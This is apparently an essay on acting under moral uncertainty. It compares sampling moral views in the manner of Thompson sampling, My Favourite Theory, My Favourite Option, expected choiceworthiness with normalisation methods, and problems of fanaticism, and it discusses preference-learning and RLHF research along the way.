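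Under Thompson sampling, the walker has a 50% chance of taking the path each day until the fear is refuted. The chance that the walker still has not tried it after ten days is about one in a thousand.

Simpler ways of experimenting do less well. A walker who tries a random route on a fixed share of days keeps doing so long after the question is settled. The walker could instead experiment less over time, taking the path with probability 1/t on day t. But suppose the fear is that wolves come only on days 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The chance that the walker never takes the path on any of those days, and so never tests the fear, is (1 − 1/2)(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/8)…, or about 29%.

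A good learner need not randomise, because planning further ahead can also lead it to explore. The walker on the road fails to learn about the path only because they look a single day ahead. Suppose an attack would lose the walker one day's reward and nothing more. Over two days, the road is worth 1.2. Trying the path on the first day is worth 0.5, and the walker can then choose the better route on the second day, which is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. That makes 1.3 in total, so a walker who plans two days ahead chooses to test the path. The doctor can also plan ahead. With three patients left, the best plan is to give Y to the first and continue with it only if it works. This cures 1.508 patients on average, compared with 1.5 if the doctor always gives X and about 1.47 under Thompson sampling.

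Planning also distinguishes between risks that Thompson sampling treats alike. If an attack would kill the walker, trying the path has an expected value of 0.5 for each remaining day, while the road is worth 0.6 a day, so the planner never tries the path. Under Thompson sampling, the walker still has a 50% chance of taking the path on the first morning. This is why Leike and colleagues need to assume that the environment is recoverable.

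Sampling has the advantage of taking little computation. Ortega and Braun point out that the computation needed to find the best plan grows exponentially with the number of rounds. With two actions and two possible results in each round, 20 rounds produce more than a trillion possible histories. Planning also depends heavily on the prior, so a walker who is wrongly convinced that the path is deadly will never find out otherwise.

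### When the world does not reveal the answer

Moral views don't yield predictions the way hypotheses about wolves do. If an agent draws T1 and acts on it, the agent sees the same results whether T1 is true or false. Someone can find out whether a steak will give them food poisoning by eating it, but the meal won't show whether eating it was permissible.

This removes the main reason for sampling. The agent's credences stay at 50%, 30% and 20%, so it keeps drawing each view at the same rate. In the drug example, the average loss per patient shrinks towards zero, but in the numerical example, sampling instead of choosing C loses 2.7 units at every choice, or 270 over 100 choices.

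Ortega and Braun note that matching probabilities is clearly suboptimal for someone who already knows the probabilities. If a lamp lights red 70% of the time and green 30%, a person who always guesses red is right 70% of the time. Someone who guesses red 70% of the time and green 30% is right only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. An agent that still samples moral views after its credences have stopped changing is in much the same position as the second person.

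People can learn about ethics from experience. Someone who lives by a demanding moral view for a year may find that some of its consequences seem intolerable, and many philosophers treat such reactions as evidence. But people can often get the same evidence by imagining the cases, without imposing the view on anybody. Experience can also mislead, since people tend to grow comfortable with whatever they habitually do. In Ortega and Braun's mathematics, an agent learns from what it observes but never from its own choice of action, because it set that action itself. The same should apply to moral views. An agent that treated having acted on T3 as evidence for T3 would become more and more confident in whichever view it drew first.

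#### What moral information is worth

Moral evidence can still be valuable, even if acting at random is a poor way to get it. Suppose the agent in the numerical example could find out for certain which view is correct before choosing. It would then choose A, B or C accordingly, with an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 40 = 16. Without this information, the best it can do is 8, by choosing C, so knowing the answer is worth up to 8 units.

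Settling a single question can provide much of this value. Suppose the agent learned only whether T3 is correct. If T3 is correct, the agent would choose C. If not, its credences in T1 and T2 would become 62.5% and 37.5%, and A would be the best option, worth 6.25. The expected value is 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 6.25 = 13, so the answer raises the expected value by 5. Real inquiry is less decisive. A year of study with a one in ten chance of revealing the correct view, and no other benefit, would be worth 0.8. All these figures assume that the views share a scale.

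The agent gets this value by thinking, reading and arguing before it acts, none of which requires a lottery. The prospect of learning more is also a reason to postpone choices that can't be undone. Some doubts that seem moral are partly factual. Someone who is unsure how much moral weight to give fish may be unsure what fish can feel, and experiments can help with that part of the question.

### When a person can say what they want

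Doubt about what another person wants is much closer to the two-drug problem, because the person can respond. Here each hypothesis is a reward function, which assigns each outcome a number for how much the person likes it. People find it hard to state such numbers, so researchers usually ask them which of two outcomes they prefer.

*Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Novoseller, Wei and colleagues, 2019) adapts Thompson sampling to this kind of feedback. In each round, the agent makes two independent draws, each consisting of a reward function and a model of how the environment responds to actions. It works out the best plan for each draw and carries out both. The user says which result is better, and the agent updates its beliefs. The agent needs two plans because a comparison gives information only about the difference between them. It must also work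 out which steps in a long sequence led the user to prefer that sequence.

Novoseller and colleagues assume that the user's satisfaction is a sum over the individual steps, and that the user is more likely to choose the better sequence when the difference is larger. With high probability, the regret then eventually grows no faster than S√(2AT log A), where S is the number of states of the environment, A the number of available actions and T the number of steps. Because this bound grows with the square root of T, the average loss per step falls towards zero. In three simulated tasks, including getting an underpowered car up a hill, the method clearly beat an earlier one that also learned from comparisons, and it was competitive with an agent that saw the true numerical rewards. The simulated users were formulas that compared hidden scores with some noise added, so the experiments tested the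 learning method and not how well the assumptions fit people.

#### Larger systems

Developers use similar comparisons to train the language models behind chatbots, a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) had a model produce 100 candidate answers to each question. The system sampled two reward functions from its current probability distribution over them and submitted the answer each scored highest for comparison. This "double Thompson sampling" needed far fewer comparisons to reach high performance than submitting two ordinary answers did. It also beat a method that always submitted the pair whose comparison was most uncertain. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that this other method can waste comparisons on answers already known to be poor.

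The system sampled only while it was learning. In testing, it returned the candidate with the highest estimated score. Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2025) make the same division in *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*. Their agent starts from old comparisons, allowing for how careful and well informed the person who made them was. It then gathers new comparisons with two draws per round, and commits to the best plan under its most probable hypothesis. They prove a bound on how far this plan falls short of the best one, and report better results than existing methods in simulations and image generation. *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation* (2025) gives a regret bound for a sampling method that does not need an explicit model of the environment.

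These designs support sampling as a way to choose what to ask, but not as a way to act on the remaining doubt, because both systems stop sampling when it's time to answer.

Work from 2026 suggests that sampling isn't essential even for choosing what to ask. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), whose team overlaps with the 2024 one, went back to choosing the most uncertain pair of answers. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, their system matched a standard method that used 200,000. They didn't compare it with double Thompson sampling, and they also changed how the model learns from each comparison, so the result doesn't overturn the earlier ranking. In *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, Kang (2026) proved that a system can keep its total regret below a fixed limit, however long it runs, without deliberate exploration.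 The proof assumes that the true reward function is among those the system considers, and that the best answer is always better than the rest by some minimum margin. The system still produces varied answers while it collects feedback, which provides some exploration, but Kang's measure of regret leaves out the reward lost by giving those answers.

*Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) compared several methods on a tutoring task. A program answered questions in two of six teaching styles, and a language model playing the student picked the answer it preferred. The paper's own method, which looks ahead to later questions, removed 44–48% of the avoidable loss from showing random pairs, while a version of Thompson sampling removed 23–38%. Most of the advantage came from a better model of how students differ from one another.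 Looking ahead made almost no difference when it was tested separately.

Even perfect knowledge of what people want would leave some of the moral question open. Puech and colleagues point out that a student may prefer a teaching style that doesn't help them learn. An agent can discover the preference by asking, but must still decide how to weigh it against the student's education.

### Who bears the cost of exploring

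Exploration involves some loss, which often falls on someone other than the agent. In the drug example, the first patient to get Y has a 46% chance of recovery instead of 50%, for the benefit of later patients. Thompson wanted to keep such sacrifices few, and a doctor can ask patients for their consent. The loss can also be trivial, as when a student sees a slightly worse explanation of a maths problem, which is easy to put right. Puech and colleagues count the loss from both answers shown to a student, so even a program that knew the student's tastes perfectly would lose something by having to show the second-best answer too.

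An agent that explores moral views in this way would do similar harm but learn much less from it. If it samples an unlikely view and pushes George in front of the trolley, George dies and the agent learns nothing about whether the view was correct. Nobody later benefits from the experiment, so the usual justification for a trial does not apply.

Where feedback is informative, an agent can still limit the harm. Russo and Van Roy show that their analysis also covers an agent that first rules out every action with an unacceptable worst case and then samples among the rest. The guarantee is weaker, because it compares the agent only with the best of the remaining actions. If a reliable simulation is available, an agent can also show a person two possible outcomes and learn from the answer before it acts. Novoseller and colleagues had their agent carry out both plans instead, because they were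 interested in settings, such as some work with robots, where nobody can predict the results well enough to simulate them.

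## Always following the most credible view

An agent that follows My Favourite Theory always acts on the moral view it finds most credible, like the person who guesses every time that the lamp will light red. Gustafsson (2022) observes in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that many people already live roughly this way, calling themselves Kantians, libertarians or utilitarians and trying to do what their view requires.

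### Ties between views and between options

In its simplest form, the rule allows any option that a view with the highest credence permits. This causes trouble when two views tie. MacAskill and colleagues imagine John, who is split evenly between a pro-choice view and a radical pro-life view. The rule would let him sabotage abortion clinics on Wednesday, because the pro-life view permits it, and punish himself for it on Thursday, because the pro-choice view permits that. It also lets Jane order the foie gras, because her favourite view ranks the two dishes equally.

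Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman fixed both problems in a 2014 paper, *In Defence of My Favourite Theory*. In their version, an option X is appropriate if and only if it meets two conditions:

1. Some view permits X, no other view is more credible than that one, and the agent has not violated it more recently than any other view that shares the top credence.
2. If any view requires another option Y instead of X, then some view that is at least as credible requires X instead of Y.

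Condition 1 stops John from alternating. After the sabotage, he has violated the pro-choice view more recently than the pro-life view, so he can't use the pro-choice view to justify punishing himself. While the tie lasts, he must keep following whichever view he happened to act on first, much as if he had picked it by lot once and never drawn again.

Under Condition 2, Jane orders the risotto, because one of her less credible views requires it and none requires the foie gras. In effect, an agent whose most credible view is indifferent between the options turns to the next most credible view, and so on down the list. This makes the rule more complicated, but it avoids a mistake that the basic sampling rule leads to.

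### The 2014 defence

The main attraction of My Favourite Theory is that the agent needs only its credences and the verdict of its most credible view, and never has to compare values across views. Gustafsson illustrates how hard such comparisons are with total and average utilitarianism. In a population of eight billion, raising average welfare by one unit raises total welfare by eight billion units. If a unit of average welfare matters as much on one view as a unit of total welfare does on the other, the average view will have almost no influence on most choices, but any other exchange rate seems arbitrary.

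Gustafsson and Torpman also argued that the rule keeps choices consistent. As long as the agent's credences don't change, all its choices come from the same view, so nobody can lead it through a series of trades that leaves it worse off, unless the view itself allows this. Gustafsson has since rejected the rule because of what can happen when credences do change. Critics had already raised two other objections, which apply even to a single choice.

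### Which views count as one

Splitting T1 in half makes an agent that follows My Favourite Theory switch from A to B. Dividing the views further can make the agent choose C. If T1 is split into three equal parts and T2 into two, no part has more than 17% credence, so T3 becomes the favourite at 20%.

Which view is most credible can depend on how moral theories are divided. In *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, MacAskill and Ord (2018) describe Sophie, who can kill one person to save ten. She has 60% credence in a form of utilitarianism that requires the killing and 40% in a view that forbids it, so following her most credible view means killing. She then learns that her utilitarianism was really two slightly different theories, and she has 30% credence in each. Both still require the killing, but her most credible view is now the one that forbids it.

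Gustafsson and Torpman reply with a principle of fine-grained individuation. Two views count as versions of the same view if and only if the agent is certain that it will never face a choice on which they disagree. This settles how to count views, but it doesn't prevent the switch. Unless the agent is certain that the two halves of T1 will never conflict, it must treat them as separate views and choose B. A slim chance of a strange choice next year can therefore change what it should do today.

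#### The prioritarian counterexample

MacAskill raised a further problem for this principle. In his example, Tracy can provide a larger total benefit that is distributed unequally, or a slightly smaller one that is distributed equally. She has 2% credence in utilitarianism, which favours the larger total. The other 98% is in prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. She is unsure how much more they matter, so she divides this credence equally among 98 versions of the view. All of them favour the equal distribution, but they count as separate views, with 1% each, because they disagree in a few rare cases. Utilitarianism is therefore her most credible view, and under the principle she should choose the unequal distribution, even though she is 98% sure that this is wrong.

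Most people are in a similar position. Tarsney describes someone with 99% credence in some form of commonsense morality and 1% in classical utilitarianism. This person is unsure exactly how wrong it is to break a promise, or whether obligations to one's children are twice or five times as strong as those to strangers. No complete version of commonsense morality gets even 1%, so under My Favourite Theory this person always acts on classical utilitarianism. High stakes can't make an agent who follows My Favourite Theory act on an unlikely view, but the agent may still act on one because it leaves fewer details open. MacAskill and Ord add that real people tend to have credence in single claims, such as "eating meat is wrong", rather than in complete theories, so they may not have a favourite theory to follow.

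Gustafsson answers that the objection must rest on one of two ideas. The first is that Tracy should do whatever is most likely to be right, but an agent that always does this is open to exploitation. The second is that the 98 versions belong together, in which case there is a non-arbitrary way to group views, and My Favourite Theory can use it. Gustafsson also considers the weaker idea that a view with a minuscule credence should never determine a choice, and argues that it leads to the same kind of problem, only less often. If the rule is biased against views with arbitrary details, such as the exact weight that prioritarians give to the worse off, Gustafsson thinks the bias may be deserved, because arbitrariness is a defect in a moral view.

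This answer is only partly convincing. A critic can judge that Tracy should choose the equal distribution without endorsing a general rule about doing what is most likely to be right, and MacAskill and colleagues reject such a rule. Grouping the versions is more promising, but it requires a way to decide where a group ends. Prioritarianism becomes utilitarianism when the extra weight for the worse off shrinks to zero, so it isn't obvious that utilitarianism belongs outside the group. Tracy should already have allowed for prioritarianism's arbitrariness when she gave it 98% credence, so penalising the view again would count the same defect twice.

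#### Grouping views that share a scale

Tarsney proposes putting moral views in the same class if something in their content allows the agent to compare their values. The agent adds up value within each class, weighting each view by its credence, and then follows the class with the highest total credence. In Tarsney's example, the many versions of commonsense morality overlap so much that they could plausibly form one class with up to 99% of the agent's credence, and classical utilitarianism would no longer determine what the agent does.

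The two halves of T1 would presumably share a scale too, so the agent would still choose A after the split. But if the agent could also compare T1 with T3, and neither with T2, the class of T1 and T3 would hold 70% of the agent's credence. C would then score 0.2 × 40 = 8 and A would score 0.5 × 10 = 5, so the agent would choose C. If it could compare all three views, it would be following the expected-value rule.

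MacAskill and colleagues object that Tracy's problem returns if she can't compare the versions of prioritarianism. It would be surprising if views with so much in common couldn't be compared, but they disagree about how to weigh benefits, which is what a comparison would have to settle. Tarsney objects instead that an agent torn between utilitarianism and Kantianism might find no basis for comparing them and would then ignore one completely, even though it seems reasonable to take both into account.

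### Following the option most likely to be permissible

Under My Favourite Option, the agent scores each option by adding up its credence in all the views that permit it, then picks the option with the highest total. This avoids the problem of counting views, because dividing a view into variants that agree about the choice doesn't change the totals.

The two rules recommend different dishes for Kira's dinner. Her most credible view, in which she has 40% credence, favours the pork pie. The linguine is best on a view with 30% credence and permissible on another with 20%, so it has a 50% chance of being permissible.

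| Case | My Favourite Theory | My Favourite Option | Sampling rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical example | A | A | A 50%, B 30%, C 20% |
| The same, with T1 split in half | B | A | A 50%, B 30%, C 20% |
| Tracy's distribution | Unequal | Equal | Unequal 2%, equal 98% |
| Kira's dinner | Pork pie | Linguine | Pie 40%, linguine 47.5%, curry 12.5% (redrawing after ties) |

However, the agent must now decide how to count its options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* mentions this problem. Suppose a donor has 60% credence that the money should go abroad and 40% that it should go to a local soup kitchen. If the options are "abroad" and "local", the money goes abroad. But suppose the 60% is split equally between views that favour bed nets and views that favour deworming pills. If the donor lists these as separate options, the soup kitchen wins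 with 40%, against 30% for each of the others.

My Favourite Option also treats permissibility as equally important on every view. Tarsney asks why permission from a demanding view, which permits only a few options, should not count for more than permission from a lenient view, which permits many. The rule can also rank options in a circle, which makes it exploitable. These are substantial problems, but in Tracy's case the rule still gives a much more sensible answer than My Favourite Theory.

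### The objection from stakes

Neither rule takes account of how much is at stake. Gustafsson presents the objection with a choice between two options, Up and Down, and two views. Call the more credible view M and the less credible one L, and suppose their credences are 55% and 45%. The argument then runs as follows:

1. On M, Up is worth 5 and Down is worth 4. On L, Up is worth 1 and Down is worth 4.
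2. The gap of 3 on L is larger than the gap of 1 on M.
3. If L is only slightly less credible than M but has much more at stake, the agent should choose the option that L favours.
4. The agent should therefore choose Down, but both My Favourite Theory and My Favourite Option select Up.

The expected-value rule supports the critic, because Up has an expected choiceworthiness of 0.55 × 5 + 0.45 × 1 = 3.2, while Down has 4. Down has the higher value as long as the agent's credence in M is below 75%.

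Defenders of My Favourite Theory reject premise 2. Each view's units are arbitrary, so dividing all of L's numbers by ten changes nothing about L. Up is then worth 0.1 on L and Down 0.4, a gap of only 0.3. The expected values become 2.795 for Up and 2.38 for Down, which reverses the verdict. Without a reason to prefer one scale to the other, the critic can't say that more is at stake on L.

This reply works well for views as far apart as total and average utilitarianism, but the critic needs only one pair of views that the agent can compare. MacAskill and Ord suggest a case in which an agent could seriously harm many people to prevent slightly greater harm to others. The agent has 51% credence that doing harm is no worse than allowing it, which makes intervening slightly better, and 49% credence that doing harm is much worse, which makes intervening gravely wrong. The agent can compare these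 views because both can agree on how bad it is for a person to suffer a given harm. Intervening because of a two-point difference in credence seems reckless. In Susan's second case, her two views also agree on the value of Anne's welfare, yet neither rule lets her split the vial, because splitting is not the best option on either view.

A defender could claim that even these comparisons are meaningless, which is much harder to believe than that some comparisons are. Tarsney concedes the point with a variant that adds up value wherever views are comparable. MacAskill and colleagues go further and argue that an agent should make trade-offs even between views that only rank options. In the numerical example, D is second-best on every view, while no option is worse than A on T2 or T3. An agent can see this without a common scale, but neither rule gives it any weight.

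### Every time, or only in proportion to credence

In the numerical example, My Favourite Theory gives the agent a better chance of acting rightly than sampling does. If an act is right only when it is the best option on the correct view, choosing A has a 50% chance of being right, while sampling has a 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 38% chance.

Over many choices, though, My Favourite Theory is the bigger gamble. An agent that follows it through 100 identical choices has a 50% chance of being right every time and a 50% chance of never being right. An agent that draws a new theory each time will be right about 50 times if T1 is correct, 30 if T2 is and 20 if T3 is. Someone who particularly wants to avoid always acting wrongly might accept being right less often on average.

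If the views share a scale, sampling has a slightly higher expected choiceworthiness here, at 5.3 against 5 for A, but only because so much is at stake on T3. If C were worth 10 on T3 instead of 40, and D's value there fell in proportion, both rules would still choose in the same way, but sampling would be worth 4.1 and A would still be worth 5.

If an agent's credence in one of two views falls from 51% to 49%, My Favourite Theory reverses every choice on which the views disagree, whereas sampling lowers the chance of following that view by two percentage points.

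In *resolving moral uncertainty with randomization*, Jacobs and Heitzig defend randomising with a case in which one view has 30% credence and favours one option, while four others share 70% and all favour another. An agent that always follows its most credible view acts against 70% of its credence every time, whereas one that samples a view does so only 30% of the time. But My Favourite Option always picks the option with 70% credence behind it, without a lottery, so the case is a better argument against relying on a single view than for choosing at random.

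## Adding up value across views

My Favourite Theory and My Favourite Option both ignore how large the gaps between options are. An agent that follows the expected-value rule takes them into account. It gives each option X a score called its expected choiceworthiness, which is the average of its choiceworthiness on all the views, weighted by the agent's credence in each:

EC(X) = p₁ × CW₁(X) + p₂ × CW₂(X) + … + pₙ × CWₙ(X)

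Here p₁ is the agent's credence in the first view and CW₁(X) is the choiceworthiness of X on that view. The agent then chooses the option with the highest score. In the numerical example, the scores are:

- A: 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0 = 5
- B: 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 4
- C: 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 40 = 8
- D: 0.5 × 6 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.2 × 9 = 6.6

The agent chooses C. It would still choose C if it split T1 into two halves, because the halves add up to the same total. If one option is better than another on some views and no worse on the rest, it always scores higher, so Jane orders the risotto. The scores also rank all the options in a single order, which keeps the agent's choices consistent as long as its credences and the scale stay fixed.

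### Treating moral doubt like any other doubt

MacAskill and Ord argue that people should handle moral uncertainty the same way as uncertainty about facts. Nobody thinks that uncertainty about biology, history and arithmetic requires a different decision theory for each subject, so an exception for morality would be arbitrary. Since the standard theory for uncertain facts is to maximise expected utility, its counterpart should be the default for uncertain values. If the right theory for facts turns out to give extra weight to bad outcomes, as the philosopher Lara Buchak has proposed, MacAskill and Ord would apply that theory to moral views as well.

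Someone unsure whether T1 is true can assign it a probability even if moral truths are necessary, so that its objective chance of being true is either 0 or 1. Mathematical truths are necessary too, yet someone who hasn't worked out the 1,000th digit of π should pay up to $1 for a bet that wins $10 if the digit is a 7.

People also can't always tell which kind of doubt they have. MacAskill and Ord describe a diner who is sure that eating people is wrong but unsure whether chickens count as persons. She doesn't know whether her doubt is about what chickens can experience or about what makes something a person. If the two kinds of doubt called for different rules, she might have to find out which she had before ordering, and it could be worth spending a lot to do so. The case is persuasive, though partly because the stakes are the same whichever doubt she has.

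Weatherson tested the analogy on choices that affect only the agent. In his example, Bob could visit an art gallery on his way home but would get no pleasure from it. Bob thinks appreciating beauty probably isn't good for a person in itself, but he isn't certain. The expected-value rule seems to imply that he should visit the gallery, but Weatherson sees no mistake in going home. MacAskill and Ord reply that the visit would take time Bob could spend on something he enjoys. They think that if he had two equally long routes home and one passed great architecture, it would be sensible to take that one. They add the case of Rebecca, who is evenly split between the view that a good life is one of pleasure and the view that it is one of self-realisation. She can have nearly the maximum of both, and they think it would be odd to insist that she pick one and give up the other.

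Another worry is that the rule demands too much. The philosopher Peter Singer argues that not giving to people in extreme poverty is as wrong as walking past a drowning child. Everyone agrees that giving is at least permissible, so even slight credence in Singer's view might seem enough to require it. MacAskill and Ord reply that people also have reasons to spend money on themselves and their families. They put the cost of doing as much good as saving a child's life at about $3,400. Most people think it would be wrong not to pay that much to save a drowning child, and probably also wrong not to pay it to prevent a one in ten chance of a child drowning. That suggests that at least ten times as much is at stake if Singer is right as if he is wrong, so 10% credence in his view is enough to require giving. The intuition is much less firm for a one in a hundred chance, so someone with less than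 1% credence may be free to keep the money. These figures are rough, but they show that whether giving is required depends on how credible Singer's view is.

The analogy is weakest where the views have no common scale. A bet on π pays the same dollars whatever the digit is, and the bettor's own preferences determine what those dollars are worth, but an agent comparing T1 with T3 has to take its numbers from two separate views. In *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, Makins (2025) considers this the source of the rule's main problems.

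### An argument from axioms

The philosopher Stefan Riedener defends adding up value in another way, with a result like one that the economist John Harsanyi proved about groups of people in 1955. With moral views in place of people, Harsanyi's argument has three premises:

1. Each view ranks lotteries in the way that expected utility theory requires.
2. The agent's overall ranking of lotteries meets the same requirements.
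3. If one lottery is better than another on some views and no worse on any, the agent ranks it higher.

An agent that accepts the premises must therefore rank options by a weighted sum of their values on the different views, with a positive weight for each view. For example, it can't prefer the sampling rule's lottery to D, because D is better on every view.

However, the theorem doesn't determine the weights. In the numerical example, weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 select C. Dividing the last weight by four selects D, and other weights select A or B. Each weight combines a credence with an exchange rate between views, and the theorem can't separate them. Riedener argues that comparisons between views result from reasonable deliberation about what to do when uncertain. On this account, an agent has to work out which trade-offs are reasonable before it can assign the weights, so the formula gives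 it little help with the hardest cases.

Critics can also reject the premises. Many moral views don't rank lotteries in the required way, and anyone who favors a worst-case rule will deny the second premise.

#### When views differ about risk

Ittay Nissan-Rozen's *Against Moral Hedging* (2015) presents a counterexample to maximising expected moral value and to a family of similar rules. MacAskill and colleagues summarise its argument as saying that one cannot plausibly take moral and factual uncertainty into account at the same time. Their reply concerns agents who are unsure how risk-averse they morally ought to be.

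Suppose an agent is evenly split between a risk-neutral view, under which a gamble is worth its average result, and a cautious view, under which the worse result gets three quarters of the weight. The agent chooses between X and Y before a coin toss.

| Option | Risk-neutral view: heads | Risk-neutral view: tails | Cautious view: heads | Cautious view: tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
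| Y | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Whether the coin lands heads or tails, X is worth 5 on average across the two views and Y is worth 4. But before the toss, X is worth 5 on the risk-neutral view and only 2.5 on the cautious one, for an average of 3.75. The agent therefore chooses Y, even though it would prefer X however the coin landed.

MacAskill and colleagues respond that someone who is unsure how risk-averse to be should not accept the dominance principle that Nissan-Rozen relies on. This is reasonable, since comparing the results one at a time leaves out the cautious view's objection to the gamble as a whole. Nissan-Rozen concludes instead that it makes no sense to compare moral value across views.

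### Exchange rates between views

In the numerical example, the exchange rate matters more than any other assumption. Suppose the agent keeps T1 and T2 as they are but multiplies all the T3 entries by the same factor, which doesn't change the moral view T3 represents. If C is then worth less than about 4.4 on T3, the agent chooses A. Between 4.4 and about 31 it chooses D, and above 31 it chooses C.

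Makins gives two reasons why a common scale can be hard to find. Two views may differ fundamentally on what makes an option choiceworthy, such as welfare on one and respect for rights on the other. Even if they agree on this, each has its own arbitrary unit of choiceworthiness.

Some comparisons are still easy. MacAskill and Ord imagine a version of utilitarianism that counts everyone's wellbeing except Richard Nixon's. It agrees with the ordinary version about everybody else, so the two clearly share a scale. Similarly, Singer's view about giving differs from common-sense morality on how much helping the distant poor matters, but agrees with it about theft, for instance. It would be very strange to deny that giving to Oxfam matters more on Singer's view than on the common-sense one.

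Total and average utilitarianism also seem to agree in favouring making an existing person better off, but this doesn't lead to a single exchange rate between them. If an agent sets the rate so that both views value this improvement equally in a population of eight billion, one unit of average welfare will count as eight billion units of total welfare. In a population of 16 billion, it would count as 16 billion units, and neither view implies that any particular population is the right one for setting the rate.

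The choice can affect what the agent does. Suppose eight billion people have a welfare of 60 each, and the agent could add another eight billion with a welfare of 50. The total would rise by 400 billion and the average would fall by 5. At the first exchange rate, the fall counts as a loss of 40 billion, so the agent should add the people unless it has more than 91% credence in the average view. At the second rate, the loss is 80 billion and the threshold is 83%. An agent with 87% credence in the average view should therefore add the people at the first rate but not at the second, so its decision would depend on an arbitrary choice of starting point.

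### Rescaling the views

An agent that can't find an exchange rate can still impose one by normalisation, which rescales each view's numbers so that all views have the same spread. In 2000, Lockhart proposed giving every view an equal range, so that each view's worst available option gets 0, its best gets 1, and the others fall in between in proportion.

In the numerical example, T1 and T2 both run from 0 to 10, so the agent divides their entries by 10 and the T3 entries by 40. D then scores 0.6 on T1, 0.6 on T2 and 0.225 on T3. The weighted totals are 0.5 for A, 0.4 for B, 0.2 for C and 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.225 = 0.525 for D. The chosen option changes from C to D because each view's best option now gets the same score.

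Equalising ranges takes account of only the best and worst options on each view, so a view that places most options at the extremes has more influence than one that places most of them near the middle. Variance normalisation corrects for this by using the values of all the options. The agent divides each view's entries by their standard deviation, which is the square root of their average squared distance from the mean. The divisors are about 3.84 for T1, 4.24 for T2 and 16.44 for T3, and D now beats A by a very small margin.

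For views that only rank options, MacAskill and Ord point to a version of the Borda rule, a voting method. On each view, an option gets one point for every option it beats and loses one for every option that beats it. The agent multiplies each score by its credence in that view and adds up the results. D scores 1 on every view, because it beats two options and loses to one.

| Method | A | B | C | D |
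|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared scale, as given | 5 | 4 | **8** | 6.6 |
| Equal range | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | **0.525** |
| Equal variance | 1.30 | 0.97 | 0.49 | **1.31** |
| Borda rule | 0.5 | 0 | −1.5 | **1** |

MacAskill and colleagues recommend expected choiceworthiness when the views share a scale, variance normalisation when each view measures the differences in value between options but those differences can't be compared across views, and the Borda rule when the views only rank options. They compare this to how someone might maximise expected value when they can assign probabilities but guard against the worst case when they can't.

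All three rescaling methods are sensitive to options the agent would never choose. For example, adding a fifth option worth −90 on T1 and 0 on the other views stretches the range of T1 from 10 to 100, so the rescaled differences between A, B, C and D on that view become ten times smaller. B now wins with 0.76, ahead of D with 0.705. Variance normalisation also switches to B. The Borda rule is vulnerable to near-copies. If the agent lists two extra options that are like B but slightly worse on every view, B's score rises to 2 and D's only to 1.8.

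When there are only two options, the methods discard all information about stakes. Every view that isn't indifferent puts one option at the top and the other at the bottom, and the distance between them is the same for all of these views. The agent then chooses whichever option has more credence behind it, as it would under My Favourite Option. In the earlier case of seriously harming many people to prevent slightly greater harm to others, the agent would intervene because of a two-point difference in credence.

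An agent can avoid these problems by normalising once, over all the choices it might ever face. A particular decision can then matter more on one view than on another, and an irrelevant option can't change the scale. But the agent has to decide which choices to include, and on some views the possible values may have no upper or lower limit.

### Fanaticism

On the original scale, T3 determines the choice in the numerical example even though the agent has only 20% credence in it. Many people would accept that result at 20% credence, but the same arithmetic applies to views that almost nobody believes.

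Suppose a stranger describes a fourth view, on which handing over one's wallet is worth 10 million units. The agent gives this view a credence of one in a million. Handing over the wallet then has an expected choiceworthiness of about 10, which beats C. If the agent lowers its credence to one in a billion, the stranger can describe a view on which the stakes are a thousand times higher. Unless the agent's credence falls at least as fast as the claims grow, a large enough claim will always make handing over the wallet the best option.

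#### Infinite stakes

The difficulty is greater when a view includes absolute prohibitions. MacAskill and Ord discuss Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie that mildly harms somebody. He has 99% credence in utilitarianism, on which lying is worth 10 for the lives minus 0.1 for the lie, or 9.9 overall. He has 1% credence in an absolutist view, on which no consequences justify a lie. If this means lying has a value of minus infinity, its expected choiceworthiness is also minus infinity, and Doug must let the ten people die.

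The philosopher Jacob Ross suggested that Doug could accept this conclusion, or that it might be irrational to have any ordinary credence in such a view. MacAskill and Ord reject both suggestions. Accepting the conclusion doesn't help, because a real person will also have some credence in a view on which failing to save the lives is infinitely wrong. Every option then has some chance of being infinitely good and some chance of being infinitely bad, so the sum is undefined and the rule gives no recommendation. Having zero credence in absolutism would mean that Doug could never change his mind, even if everybody else came to accept it after long reflection.

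Their main reply is that uncertainty about facts raises the same problem. A person can't rule out that going to church leads to an infinitely good afterlife, and decision theorists have no fully satisfactory account of how to handle that possibility. Whatever solves the problem for facts, they argue, should solve it for morality. This is a fair defence of the analogy, but it doesn't tell Doug what to do. The solutions also may not carry over neatly. For example, a rule to ignore all probabilities below one in a million wouldn't affect a moral view with 1% credence.

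Another common suggestion is to put an upper limit on value. The forum post *Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty* argues that this fails for anyone who isn't sure there is one. Suppose one option yields 50,000 units of value if value is bounded, and another yields 10 billion units if it isn't. An agent with 50% credence in each possibility should apparently prefer the second option. If value is unbounded, a gamble with infinite expected value is better still, so the agent should prefer that gamble to the first option too. The first comparison is the weak step because it assumes that a unit means the same on both views. An agent that normalised the views could reject that comparison.

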